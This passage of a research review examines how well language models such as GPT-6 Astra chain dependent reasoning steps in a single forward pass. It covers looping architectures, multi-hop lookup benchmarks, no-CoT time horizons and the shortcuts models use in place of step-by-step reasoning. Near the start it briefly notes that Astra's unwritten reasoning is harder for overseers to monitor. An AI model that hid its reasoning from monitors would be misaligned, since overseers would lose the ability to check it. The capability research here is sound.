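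### Does looping explain Astra's results?

Astra can follow much longer chains of dependent steps without writing them down than earlier OpenAI models could, and people disagree about whether looping is the reason. In his essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) credits better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. He writes that as pretraining improves, models become much smarter even without putting their reasoning into words. The essay does not discuss looping. Gizmodo reports a related argument from Tomek Korbak, another OpenAI researcher, that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor because the model is more intelligent, not because of changes in architecture.

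Critics reply that greater intelligence does not explain how Astra fits the steps into one pass. If a question chains five remembered facts and the model has not memorised any of the combinations, it has to retrieve all five in order within one pass, and something about Astra must make that possible. Looping would give the model several chances to use the same stored facts, even if its total depth is no more than twice GPT-4's.

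But earlier models may already have had plenty of layers. Claude Opus 4 answered only 5% of Greenblatt's questions with three chained facts, though a model of its size very likely has enough layers for three lookups. Better training could help a model use the layers it has, for example by storing useful facts at several depths or by teaching it a lookup routine that works in any layer. Astra also does better than its predecessors on puzzles that only involve swapping values between variables, with no facts to retrieve. Easier access to stored facts can't explain that improvement, but repeating a useful routine might.

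Doubling the depth could also more than double the length of the tasks that a model can do without written steps, measured by the time people need for them. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate, from experiments on open-weight models, that 1.3 times as many layers go with tasks twice as long. At that rate, doubling the layers would make the tasks about six times as long, since 1.3^2.6 is about 2 and 2^2.6 is about 6. According to the article, several other differences between the models could have affected the estimate, and extra loops probably help less than extra layers.

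OpenAI could test the explanation directly by training two versions of a model on the same data, one looped and the other with the same depth in separate layers. If Astra's loop count is adjustable, the company could also run Astra on the same puzzles with different numbers of loops. Outsiders can run these experiments on open-weight looped models, but they can't change the number of loops in Astra.

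## How accurate models are as the number of steps grows

Outsiders can test GPT-6 Astra by adding steps to a puzzle one at a time and seeing where the model starts to fail, though they can't change its number of layers. Researchers have run such tests with invented names, random networks and ordinary facts. The results are easy to misread without some arithmetic.

### Reading a score

A model that knows nothing still gets about half of all yes-or-no questions right. The usual correction turns a guesser's score into 0 and leaves a perfect score at 1:

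corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

In the code where ten nonsense words stand for digits, chance is 10%, so a score of 55% becomes 0.45 / 0.9, or 50%, after correcting for chance. On yes-or-no questions, where chance is 50%, the same score becomes 10%.

A model also has more chances to make a mistake on a longer chain. If errors are independent, a model that is 90% accurate on a single step will be about 66% accurate on four steps (0.9⁴) and 35% on ten. A tester can check for this pattern by dividing the score at each length by the score for chains one step shorter. If the ratio stays the same, independent errors are enough to explain the decline. If the ratio keeps dropping, the model may be running out of something it needs for longer chains, such as layers.

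Subramani's samples are also small, with 20 tries per model for most questions. A model that gets a question right 14% of the time will still fail all 20 tries about once in twenty (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a score of 0 out of 20 doesn't rule out a true rate of 14%, and 20 out of 20 doesn't rule out 86%. Repeated tries also measure only how reliably a model answers that one question, and another question of the same length may be much harder.

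### Chains that are entirely in the prompt

With repeats, Claude Opus 4.5 followed chains of up to three of Greenblatt's lookup tables perfectly and chains of four more than 75% of the time. Perfect scores on three lookups suggest that a single lookup almost never fails, so by the product rule, accuracy on four should be close to 100%.

Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, found a similar drop in accuracy on longer chains. They built chains of real facts from Wikidata, a public database, such as one linking a film to its director and the director to a year of birth, and gave every item an invented name. Each prompt also contained 16 decoy chains with the same kinds of link, so a model couldn't succeed by picking out the only birth year it saw. The table shows the results with reasoning switched off for Kimi, which did best on long chains among the three models they report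 in detail.

| Hops | Kimi's accuracy | Share of the accuracy at one hop fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | |
| 3 | 99% | 99% |
| 4 | 81% | 82% |
| 5 | 58% | 72% |
| 6 | 29% | 50% |

If Kimi's errors at three hops were ordinary slips, the product rule would predict 98% at six hops. The other two models, DeepSeek and Nemotron, did no better than guessing by five and six hops respectively. (Picking the end of one of the 17 chains at random would give about 6%.)

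Longer chains also make the prompt longer. Seventeen chains of three contain 51 facts, and 17 chains of six contain 102. The extra length probably explains only a small part of the drop, because the same models can find a single link in a long list almost every time. Detkov and colleagues tested this by listing the links in random networks of 50 to 60 points, each with about three links. Each prompt listed roughly 80 links and asked for a point exactly one, two or three links from a given start. All three models named a direct neighbour at least 99% of the time.

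The models named a point two links away only 9% to 40% of the time, and a point three links away 12% to 24% of the time. The three-link results are no better than guessing, so they are not evidence that accuracy levels off. In a network like this, about eight points are two links from the start and about 14 are three links away, so a random pick would be right roughly 15% of the time for two links and 25% for three.

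A model that answers every two-hop question about invented people can still fail at two hops in a network. In the questions about people, each lookup has a single result, and the question specifies which relation to follow. A point in the network has several neighbours, and attention may mix them together instead of following one. The model also has to avoid going back to the start. The number of hops is therefore a poor measure of difficulty unless the tests are otherwise alike.

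GPT-6 Astra does much better than GPT-5.5 on long chains. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 63% on a task called n-hop lookup, while Astra scored 100%, including on questions with ten hops. The set has 1,000 questions, so luck is not a realistic explanation. Even if only 100 of them had ten hops, Astra's true error rate at that length would very likely be below 3%. The testers used different prompts and settings for the two models, but that is unlikely to account for a gap of 37 points. A perfect score on ten hops doesn't show that Astra took ten steps in a row, because the doubling method would need only a few rounds.

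### Training for longer chains

Training may overcome the failures at five or six hops. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) trained small models to handle far longer chains of made-up rules. Each prompt contains many rules such as "if Alex is a zorbi, then Alex is a plink". Two chains of rules start from the same property, and the model has to name, in a single pass, the next property on the one that leads to the goal. The problem's "lookahead" is the number of steps the model has to look ahead to tell the chains apart.

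Training began with lookaheads of up to 8. Whenever the model reached 98% accuracy, Huang and colleagues raised the maximum by 8. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model by current standards, eventually got 98% of problems right with lookaheads of up to 256. An identical model that trained on the full range from the start got stuck at about 45%. Picking one of the two chains at random would do about as well, so that model had probably learned to find the two candidates but not to choose between them.

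A lookahead of 256 is far larger than the model's number of layers, so the model must have some way to follow several rules in a single layer.

Progress slowed as training went on. For three Pythia models, with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion weights, the fitted curves level off at lookaheads of 51, 82 and 235. These ceilings are extrapolations, and different training might raise them. With the same amount of computation, the 1.4-billion-weight model reached a lookahead of 63 if it had already been trained on ordinary text, compared with 23 if it had not.

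All this training was on one kind of problem, so the results show what a model can be trained to do in a single pass, not what a general-purpose model will do with a new code.

### Chains of remembered facts

Models do much worse when they have to recall the links from memory. Greenblatt wrote questions that combine well-known facts in ways nobody is likely to have written down. A three-hop question might go from an element to its atomic number, then to the US state that joined the Union in that position, then to that state's motto. He avoided phrases such as "17th US president", which is so common a description of Andrew Johnson that a model hardly has to look anything up. A model that always gave the most likely answer would score below 5%.

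Even with filler tokens, accuracy fell from 60% on two hops to 34% on three for Gemini 3 Pro, from 31% to 7% for Claude Opus 4, and from 9.7% to 3.9% for GPT-4. On four hops, every model scored at or near chance.

Gaps in knowledge explain almost none of this. Claude Opus 4.5 knew 99.7% of the single facts and answered 96.8% of the full questions correctly when it could write out its reasoning, but without written steps it did worse than Opus 4.

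In the same set of experiments, accuracy fell sharply when a lookup depended on the result of earlier steps. A model adding two remembered numbers can look up both at once. Claude Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of these sums right with repeats, and Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0% with filler. Greenblatt then asked for the name of the element whose atomic number equals the sum, using a slightly narrower range of facts, and scores fell to 7.3% and 36.0%. Both models surely know the elements by number, but they can't start this last lookup until they have the sum.

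Wrong answers can still contain a lot of correct work. When Gemini 3 Pro added six remembered numbers, its answer was within 10 of the right total 75% of the time, although a typical total was 288.

Accuracy also depends on which facts the questions use. Claude Opus 4's score on two-hop questions rose from 31% to 52% when the facts were more familiar, so a two-hop score applies only to the set of questions used to measure it.

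### When the facts have never appeared together

A model may answer some questions about real people by directly associating the starting point with the answer, such as "Imagine" with Yoko Ono. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) tried to exclude such questions. They searched 4.8 billion documents and kept a question only if its starting point and answer never occurred in the same document. They also discarded questions that a model could answer without being given the starting point.

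On the remaining questions, counting only those for which the model knew both single facts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 8.4% and GPT-4o scored 7.6%. GPT-4o scored 92.8% when it could write out its steps. Scores without written steps were about three times as high on average on a similar set of questions that lacked these precautions.

Accuracy varied widely with the type of intermediate value. Both models got more than 80% of questions right when the value was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a university is located. They got about 6% right when it was a year, as in a question about who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year someone was born. The overall scores are low mostly because around 96% of the questions go through a year. Yang and colleagues suspect that models do well with countries because facts about a country appear together more often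 in training data.

A stricter check was possible with OLMo 7B, a small model whose training data is public. The check covered only questions whose starting point and answer had never appeared in the same training sequence. The model knew both single facts for 110 of these questions at some stage of its training, and at some stage it also answered 13 of those two-hop questions correctly. That is few, but the correct answers are hard to explain unless the model sometimes combined facts.

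Invented facts offer more control. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* describes training four models, including GPT-4o, on statements about who fictional people are married to and where each spouse was born. The training also included answers to two-hop questions about 450 couples, to teach the models to combine such facts. The models then had to say where someone's spouse was born for 243 other couples. They knew the individual facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they didn't.

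The researchers suspected that some facts were stored in the wrong order, with the birthplace in a lower layer than the marriage. But if facts were stored in random layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, so this problem alone should leave accuracy at around 50%. Forcing a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, to store the marriages in lower layers didn't help. Neither did training it to form the spouse's name in a hidden state partway up the layers.

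The same model sometimes succeeded when only one fact was new. For instance, after learning a fictional person's favourite programming language, it sometimes answered correctly when asked who created that person's favourite language. It recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones, so the product rule predicts about 64% accuracy on questions that combine them, but its accuracy was roughly 20%. No training text connects the fictional person with the language's creator, so these correct answers are strong evidence that a model can combine two remembered facts in one pass, though not reliably.

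Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models from scratch on 100,000 invented people. For people who had never appeared in a two-hop statement in training, the models recalled up to 97% of single facts but answered only 1% or 2% of two-hop questions correctly. For people who had appeared in such statements, two-hop accuracy reached 76% with the best version of the training. Three-hop accuracy stayed at 1% or 2% in every version. They conclude that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general way to combine facts.

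The largest model in that study had 774 million weights, so frontier models may not fail in the same way. Gemini 3 Pro answered most of Greenblatt's two-hop questions correctly, even though they combine facts in such unusual ways that many of the combinations are unlikely to have appeared in its training data.

### What a rule in the prompt makes easier

Detkov and colleagues also asked their questions without the facts in the prompt, using only chains for which the model knew every fact. At two hops, the three models got 37% to 64% right from memory and 100% with the facts in the prompt. At six hops, they got 2% to 6% right from memory and 4% to 29% with the facts in the prompt, and the difference had nearly disappeared for the weaker models.

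When a rule is in the prompt, the model doesn't have to retrieve it from its weights. That retrieval can fail if one step's result arrives after the layer that stores the next fact. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* suggests another obstacle. A model that learns Russ is married to Hay learns to produce "Hay" as an output, but learning where Hay was born teaches it to respond to "Hay" as an input. The hidden state that makes the model say "Hay" may therefore not trigger the second fact. When both facts are in the prompt, the model needs no stored association, and attention can fetch them at almost any layer.

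However, each step still depends on earlier ones, and each round of lookups takes some layers. This is probably one reason models fail on long chains even when every fact is in the prompt. An invented code is therefore a good test of dependent steps, because the model mostly doesn't have to recall facts from training but still has to work through the steps in order.

Invented names themselves make the task somewhat harder. When Detkov and colleagues put the facts in the prompt under their real names, among real decoys, the three models scored 36% to 71% at six hops, compared with 4% to 29% with invented names. With real names, the models could draw on memorized facts as well as the prompt, and perhaps on loose associations between a chain's first and last names. A model's score on an invented code may therefore underestimate how well it follows long chains in everyday text.

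### A chain that grows from the front

Astra is also much better than earlier OpenAI models at chains of remembered facts. Subramani wrote 24 questions and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol answer them without writing out steps. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every one, though both failed completely on the letter-pair cipher.

Four of the questions have the same ending. The shortest asks which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. The longer ones replace "Belgrade" with a description, then replace part of that description with another description. In the table, each lookup is one step, and so is counting the letters.

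| Where the question starts | Steps | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Tries per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The Danube, whose last capital city downstream is Belgrade | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Ulm, whose longest river is the Danube | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The city where Einstein was born, which is Ulm | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |

The difference between 70% and 62% is small enough to be chance. The fall to 20% is larger, and surprising because Einstein's birthplace is an easy fact. Adding a step seems to lower accuracy more than having to recall an obscure fact does.

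Most surnames have between four and ten letters, so a random guess among the seven corresponding elements would be right about one time in seven. Astra's 20% is 4 correct answers out of 20, which isn't clearly better than chance. Sol's 30% may also include lucky guesses. But models don't guess at random, and one that favours the wrong element can fail 50 times in a row, as Sol did.

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage roughly four or five hops, and Sol two or three, when at least one hop needs a fairly rare fact. He acknowledges that Astra may have skipped steps on some questions. One question starts from a description of a national flag and ends with a physicist. Astra scored 100% on it and Sol 5%, but the physicist is so famous that some of the clues may be enough to get the answer.

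### Puzzles in which the model has to find the rule

Unlike the tasks so far, ARC-AGI puzzles require the model to work out what to do before doing it. Each puzzle shows several coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 is the harder successor to ARC-AGI-1. According to the *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026), each puzzle in its test sets was solved by at least two people within two attempts.

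*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives scores for these and many other tasks, all without written reasoning:

| Task | What the solver has to do | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Find a rule that changes grids and apply it | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | The same, with harder rules | 1% | 55% |
| Linguistics-olympiad puzzles | Work out an unfamiliar language from examples | 31% | 52% |
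| Chess puzzles | Find the best move | 34% | 78% |
| Tower of London | Plan moves that rearrange balls on pegs | 37% | 70% |
| Logic puzzles | Combine clues to match up people and things | 3% | 35% |
| Sudoku | Fill a grid without repeating digits | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen | The same, with arithmetic conditions | 3% | 15% |

The rise from 1% to 55% on ARC-AGI-2 is striking because a model that answers in one pass can't try out a rule in writing and discard it. The figures aren't comparable with official ARC scores, since the questions here have single-token answers and the official test requires the whole grid. Many ARC puzzles are also public, so Astra may have seen some of them in training.

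The linguistics scores need more caution, because the answers can be several words long and a model may already know something of the languages.

### Measuring puzzles in minutes

Nobody can easily count the steps in a chess puzzle or an ARC grid, so researchers often compare such tasks by how long they take people. Greenblatt, in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, applied this idea to easy maths problems, with a method developed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The method fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success, p, to the time t that a person needs:

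p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ˢ)

When t equals h, p is one half, so h is called the 50% time horizon. The number s measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The estimate for Astra started from 31 sets of short-answer questions. Fitting a curve was hard because Astra got nearly everything right in several sets, while some of its worst results were on puzzles that take people only a minute or two. The fitted curve was almost flat, with s at 0.28 and h at 2.5 hours. The 95% interval for h ran from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest task. Taken literally, the curve implies that Astra, without writing out any steps, could solve 27% of tasks that take a person 96 hours.

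The testers found that implausible, so they added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting from 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This lowered h to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Their own best guess is 15 to 40 minutes. Their estimate for GPT-5.5 was 3 minutes, though its interval also reached about an hour. The UK AI Security Institute separately estimated 30 minutes for Astra on maths alone.

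The estimate depends heavily on how many imaginary tasks are added. With only three sets, lasting 4, 8 and 16 hours, the estimate is 43 minutes and the interval extends to 5.1 hours. If the tasks that Astra has mastered are left out and no imaginary tasks are added, the estimate is 9.2 minutes.

One reader objected that the assumption of total failure contradicts the curve the testers were fitting. The testers replied that the curve means little when a model gets nearly everything right, and that Astra already fails many short puzzles, so it would surely fail some very long ones. Their reply is reasonable, but it makes the upper end of the estimate a judgement rather than a measurement. The lower end is steadier, at roughly 8 to 13 minutes with or without the imaginary tasks.

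Astra's horizon is 19 minutes, but on the same curve it reaches 80% success only on tasks that take a person about a minute and a half. Human time is also a poor guide to the number of dependent steps. Someone who knew the facts could answer Subramani's question about Einstein's birthplace in under two minutes, but Astra usually gets it wrong. A competition problem might take the same person half an hour because she has to find the right idea, which Astra may recognise immediately.

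### What Astra still gets wrong

Astra's accuracy has improved very unevenly, rising from 63% to 100% on chains of lookups but only from 25% to 31% on sudoku. It still fails 85% of the time on KenKen, a puzzle in which no digit may repeat in a row or column and the digits in each outlined group must give a stated result, such as a sum of 7 or a product of 12. Astra's 50% time horizon is about 15 seconds when fitted to KenKen results alone.

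In a chain of lookups, each result determines the next step, but in KenKen several digits may fit a square at first. A person tries one and goes back if it leads to a contradiction. A model that answers in one pass can't go back, so it would have to follow many possibilities at once. This may be why Astra's skill with chains has helped so little with KenKen. Chess puzzles also involve looking at alternatives, but familiar patterns of pieces can suggest a good move without much search.

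Astra also scored only 20%, up from 4% for GPT-5.5, on hash, a task named after functions that scramble an input through a fixed series of operations. Adding filler tokens raised the score by at most 4.5 points.

These results date from September 2026. OpenAI released a newer frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*), so the scores may already understate what the best models can do in one pass.

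## Telling rule use from copying and other shortcuts

A perfect score like GPT-6 Astra's on ten-hop lookups doesn't show how the model found the answers. Testers can learn more from prompts in which the rule and a suspected shortcut lead to different answers. Changing zib from 4 to 9, for example, exposes a model that only copies the 5 in the definition of dax.

Using a new code for every prompt rules out memorised answers, but the prompt still contains plenty that the model could copy. Worked examples can make copying harder to rule out, since one of them may closely resemble the question.

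### Copying an example or following the definitions

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a test in which the most similar example is misleading. Each prompt introduces a made-up language with lines like these:

| Line in the prompt | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|
| small dap = dap-il | "Small" adds -il |
| big trum = trum-or | "Big" adds -or |
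| one fen = fen-um | "One" adds -um |
| many pab = pab-nak | "Many" adds -nak |
| small one gib = gib-il-um | The size ending comes first |
| small many vok = vok-il-nak | The same |
| big one zud = zud-or-um | The same |
| big many wug = ? | |

The first four lines define the endings, which together give the answer wug-or-nak. A model that copies the endings from the example closest to the question, "big one zud", answers wug-or-um instead. Yang and colleagues drew new words, new endings and a new missing combination for every prompt.

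They then compared how likely the model thought each of the two forms was:

P(copy) = p(wug-or-um) / (p(wug-or-um) + p(wug-or-nak))

If a model gives wug-or-um a probability of 6% and wug-or-nak 2%, P(copy) is 0.06/0.08, or 75%. This measure ignores the other 92% of the probability, so the researchers also recorded how often the correct form was the most likely of the four possible combinations (25% by chance), and how often the model wrote it when given no options. They tested 17 models and grouped them by P(copy), with cut-offs at 70% and 30%.

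| Group | Models | P(copy) | Correct form likeliest of four | Model writes correct form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly copy | 6 | 73–91% | 1–12% | 0–5% |
| In between | 3 | 49–58% | 11–34% | 1–6% |
| Mostly follow the definitions | 8 | 0–21% | 69–100% | 30–93% |

Size doesn't explain the grouping. Pythia-12B mostly copies, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B mostly follows the definitions. The amount of training may matter more, since five of the six models that mostly copy are Pythia models, which were trained on only about 300 billion tokens. But OLMoE still did worse than chance after training on 5 trillion.

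Calling these models copiers is slightly misleading. Pythia-410M has the highest P(copy), at 91%, but it wrote the copied form in only 13% of its replies and gave the word just one ending in 56%. The label also depends on how the test items are written. When two-character codes replaced the made-up words and endings, Pythia-2.8B's P(copy) fell from 73% to 38%, although the models stayed in the same order.

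Tokenisation also affected accuracy. In a version with real endings from Southern Quechua, an Andean language, four Qwen models ranked the correct form first at least 83% of the time when each ending was a separate token. In standard spelling, where tokens often run across the boundary between a word and its ending, the best model did so only 42% of the time.

A low P(copy) is good evidence that a model follows the definitions, but not that it performs dependent steps. Both forms begin with "wug-or", which cancels out of the ratio, so P(copy) measures only whether the model looks up "many" or copies the -um. Even producing the full word takes two lookups that don't depend on each other.

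### Which words control the answer

Yang and colleagues also blocked attention to find out which words the answer depended on. Attention blocking stops the position that produces the answer from attending to chosen tokens. Other positions can still attend to those tokens, so some of their information may reach the answer indirectly. Deleting the words is a cruder test because it also changes everything the model computes after them.

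Pythia-2.8B typically gave the copied form about eight times the probability of the correct one. Blocking attention to the misleading ending (the -um in "zud-or-um") made the correct form about 13 times as likely as the copy. Qwen3-8B normally gave the correct form about 7,000 times the probability of the copy. Blocking attention to the word "many" in the question made the copy four or five times as likely as the correct form. These ratios come from average differences in log-probability. Blocking attention to unrelated lines made little difference to either model.

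Without access to "many", Qwen3-8B has no good reason to choose -nak, so the correct form was bound to lose its lead. But the model favoured the copy instead of becoming neutral, which suggests that it has some tendency to copy too and that the question normally overrides it.

The Pythia models can use the request to find a suitable example in the prompt, but they can rarely build a form without one. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced the hidden state at the requested word, such as "many", with the state from a prompt that asked for "one". If the prompt had already shown the newly requested combination on another word, the Pythia models wrote the matching form 59% to 69% of the time. If it hadn't, they did so at most 8% of the time, compared with 91% for Qwen3-8B.

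### When the question takes control

Yang and colleagues ran the test on published versions of OLMo-2-7B saved throughout its training and fitted curves to estimate when each ability appeared.

| Tokens of training | What the model could do |
|---|---|
| 11 billion | Repeat the new word in its answer |
| 76 billion | Give the right ending for the first property, such as size, 70% of the time |
| 224 billion | Write half of the combinations that the prompt had shown |
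| 336 to 630 billion | The requested word began to affect the answer more than the misleading ending did |
| About 1.5 trillion | Rank the correct form first more often than chance |
| About 3.6 trillion | Write the correct form 15% of the time |

The model was therefore using the question long before doing so improved its score. Part of the delay is probably due to how the test measures progress. If the probability of the correct form rises steadily, attention blocking can detect the change early, but the ranking changes only when the correct form overtakes the others.

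The gap also depends on the task. With the two-character codes, the two changes came at about the same time in OLMo-2-7B: accuracy passed chance at about 143 billion tokens, and the question controlled the answer by 168 billion. When Yang and colleagues trained Pythia-1.4B directly on the endings task, both changes happened within 20 training steps. They followed 17 training runs, of which seven ended above chance. In all seven, there was at least a first sign that the question controlled the answer no later than the rise in accuracy. In one of these, the older OLMo-7B, that control came and went for a long time.

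They then continued training SmolLM2-1.7B, a small model that mostly copied, on text that included 3% short documents that define invented endings and then prompt for them. After 50 million tokens, P(copy) had fallen from 82% to almost zero. After a billion tokens, the model wrote the correct form 99% of the time. Training on ordinary passages that define a term and use it later had no such effect, and the model wrote only 1% of forms correctly.

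To suppress copying in a smaller version of SmolLM2, Yang and colleagues penalised ten attention heads for attending to the misleading ending until the heads almost stopped attending to it. P(copy) still ended up at about 57%, and the model never wrote a correct form. Practice at looking up endings worked much better, even when every combination in the practice questions had already appeared on another word.

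However, this training produced a narrow skill. Five models with seven or eight billion weights learned to write at least 91% of the forms correctly, but they did not consistently improve on other tasks that involve combining rules, and OLMo-2-7B scored 17 to 22 points lower on one of them. Practice with exercises about invented labels raised SmolLM2-1.7B's accuracy at sorting questions into categories with made-up names by 17.6 points but didn't help with the endings. A model that does well after practising one format may have learned only to handle that format.

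### Algebra with letters that change their meaning

Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, looked for several shortcuts at once. They trained a small four-layer transformer on facts about mathematical groups. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two members into a member of the same set and follows a few rules. For example, the hours on a four-hour clock, 0 to 3, form a group under addition, and adding 2 to 3 gives 1.

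The model receives letters instead of numbers. If k, b, t and m stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3, then "bt = m" means that 1 + 2 = 3. In the next sequence, the same letters may stand for different numbers or belong to another group, so the model has to work out their meaning from the facts in that sequence.

The model became nearly perfect, even on questions whose answer it couldn't copy from an earlier fact. To find out how, Todd and colleagues wrote sequences that each contained the facts needed for one method. When they tested a method other than copying, they removed the facts that would allow simple copying. The table illustrates each method with the four-hour clock and gives the model's accuracy on the real tests.

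| Method | Facts in the prompt | Question | How to get the answer | Accuracy with 50 facts | Accuracy with 100 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | bt = m | bt | Repeat m | 100% | 100% |
| Commutative copying | bt = m | tb | Swap the letters and copy m | 98% | 99% |
| Identity recognition | kb = b | kt | k leaves other letters unchanged, so the answer is t | 99% | 100% |
| Cancellation | bk = b, bt = m, bm = k | bb | b, m and k are taken, which leaves t | 97% | 92% |
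| Associativity | tm = b, bt = m, mm = t | bb | Combine the three facts to get t | 60.2% | 56.5% |

Cancellation works because b gives a different result with each letter it combines with. The three facts use up b, m and k, so bb can only be t. Associativity means that the grouping of the letters doesn't matter, so the model can replace the second b with tm and regroup:

bb = b(tm) = (bt)m = mm = t

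Here the model has to find that bt is m before it can look up mm. None of the other methods needs such a chain of facts, and associativity is the only one the model handles badly. Even 60% may overstate its ability to chain facts, because it can narrow the choice to letters from the right group, rule out a few and guess.

The overall score hid this weakness because the model seldom needed associativity. On average across sequence lengths, copying alone was enough for 68% of the ordinary training problems, and swapping the letters solved another 12%. Of the problems where neither method worked, identity recognition and cancellation together solved 68%, and associativity was needed for only another 17%.

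Todd and colleagues also trained models of other sizes, and those with wide enough hidden states scored between 52% and 88% on associativity, so the 60% isn't a fixed limit for small transformers. Extra layers didn't reliably help, since a two-layer model scored 78% and an eight-layer model scored 52%. The models may therefore have more trouble finding the chain than following it. Nothing in the question "bb" points to tm, so the model has to search for a pair of letters that equals b and also fits the other facts, whereas a chain of lookups needs no search.

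A single attention head did most of the copying, sometimes when copying gave the wrong answer. In some groups, swapping two letters can change the result. On swapped questions from those groups, the head's top choice matched the letter the head attended to most 97% of the time but was correct only 32.5% of the time.

The model recognized identities less crudely. For "kt", one head made both k and t more likely as answers, and another made k less likely if a fact like "kb = b" showed that k was the identity. When Todd and colleagues inserted a false fact of this kind and shifted the model's hidden states in the direction that marks identity questions, the model treated the wrong letter as the identity 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the letter's position in the question.

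Identity recognition and cancellation follow from the rules of groups, so it makes more sense to count them as rule use than as shortcuts, even though they skip the calculation a tester might have had in mind. Answers reached this way aren't evidence that the model carried out a long chain of steps.

### Guessing between two chains

If a prompt contains only one chain of facts, the model may be able to answer without following it. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) showed this with LLaMA2-7B, a 2023 model, in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*. In one kind of prompt, a species called Zynthor belongs to the genus Gryvus, Gryvus belongs to the family Myralin, and the model has to name Zynthor's family. Adding a second chain about another species roughly halved the probability of the right answer and left the two families about equally likely. The model had probably picked out the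 names that could be families without connecting either to Zynthor.

To see how such guessing could work, they trained a transformer with three layers and one attention head per layer on random chains. Each prompt contained five chains, and the model had to name the end of one of them. At first it learned to pick one of the five ends at random. After about 800 training steps, it suddenly began to find the right one.

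The guessing method can be written as a sum. Take two chains, A → B → C and D → E → F. The model roughly adds up the letters that come after an arrow and subtracts those that come before one:

(B + C + E + F) − (A + B + D + E) = C + F − A − D

B and E cancel out because each appears on both sides of an arrow. That leaves C and F with equal scores, whether the question is about A or D. With only one chain, this method always gives the right answer, so a test needs a second chain to distinguish it from reasoning.

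The later method follows the chain, one layer at a time:

1. In the first layer, each letter after an arrow picks up the letter before it. The column above the first B now also holds A, and the column above C also holds B.
2. In the second layer, the question "A" attends to the column that holds A as the earlier letter, and copies B from it.
3. In the third layer, the question uses B in the same way and finds C.

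These are two dependent steps, with B as the intermediate value. The method needs one more layer than there are hops, whereas the doubling method needs far fewer layers for long chains. Guo and colleagues point out that the small model learned this slower method, but both methods take three layers for two hops, so the result is weak evidence about what training would produce for longer chains.

They also trained LLaMA2-7B on 1,000 prompts, each with one distracting chain. The model then usually answered correctly even with four distracting chains, as one would expect if it had learned to follow the chain it was asked about. This evidence is indirect, because another method that connects the question to its own chain could generalise equally well.

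Two somewhat newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, behaved much like LLaMA2-7B when there was one distracting chain but favoured the right answer when there were more. Larger current models don't have this problem with two hops. In Detkov and colleagues' tests, Kimi answered every two-hop question correctly despite 16 decoy chains.

### Adding up the numbers as written

Arithmetic puzzles like the one about zib allow another shortcut. In this puzzle, the values are 7, 4 and 8:

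> a = 5 + 2; b = a − 3; c = b + 4; what is c?

A model could also get 8 by adding the numbers with their signs as written, 5 + 2 − 3 + 4. This shortcut fails if the second definition becomes b = 9 − a. Then a is 7 and b is 2, so the right answer is 6. The shortcut gives 9 − 5 + 2 + 4 = 10, which is wrong because the minus sign should apply to both the 5 and the 2.

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained small 12-layer models on puzzles of this type. When the definitions always came in the order needed to solve each puzzle, the model learned to calculate step by step. It solved 99% of six-step puzzles after training on at most five steps.

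A model trained on shuffled definitions did much worse on puzzles that subtract a variable, even when the test listed the definitions in order. On that test, it solved 92% of five-step puzzles with no such subtraction, 20% of those with one and 4% of those with two. GPT-4o, tested without written steps, fell from nearly 100% to about 30% on three-step puzzles when both later steps subtracted a variable. It did better on nine-step puzzles without such subtractions.

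Lin and colleagues conclude that language models rely on shortcuts rather than reasoning step by step. The results are strong evidence that the number of steps alone didn't determine GPT-4o's accuracy. But the drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the model used this shortcut, because it may be worse at subtracting intermediate values. A more direct test would check whether its wrong answers are the ones the shortcut gives, such as 10 instead of 6.

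The model can combine the definitions correctly if it changes the necessary signs, which here gives 9 − 5 − 2 + 4.

### From small models to frontier models

Most of these experiments used models with a few million to 13 billion weights, and researchers can rarely look inside the strongest models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks when a finding about one model justifies a claim about another. He points out that two models may have parts that do the same job but are in different places or form at different times.

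For example, he studied attention heads that attend to the previous token, using nine training runs for each of four small Pythia models. These heads formed after about two billion tokens in every run, but in different layers, even between runs of the same design. It is therefore more reasonable to expect a larger model to have such heads somewhere than in a particular layer.

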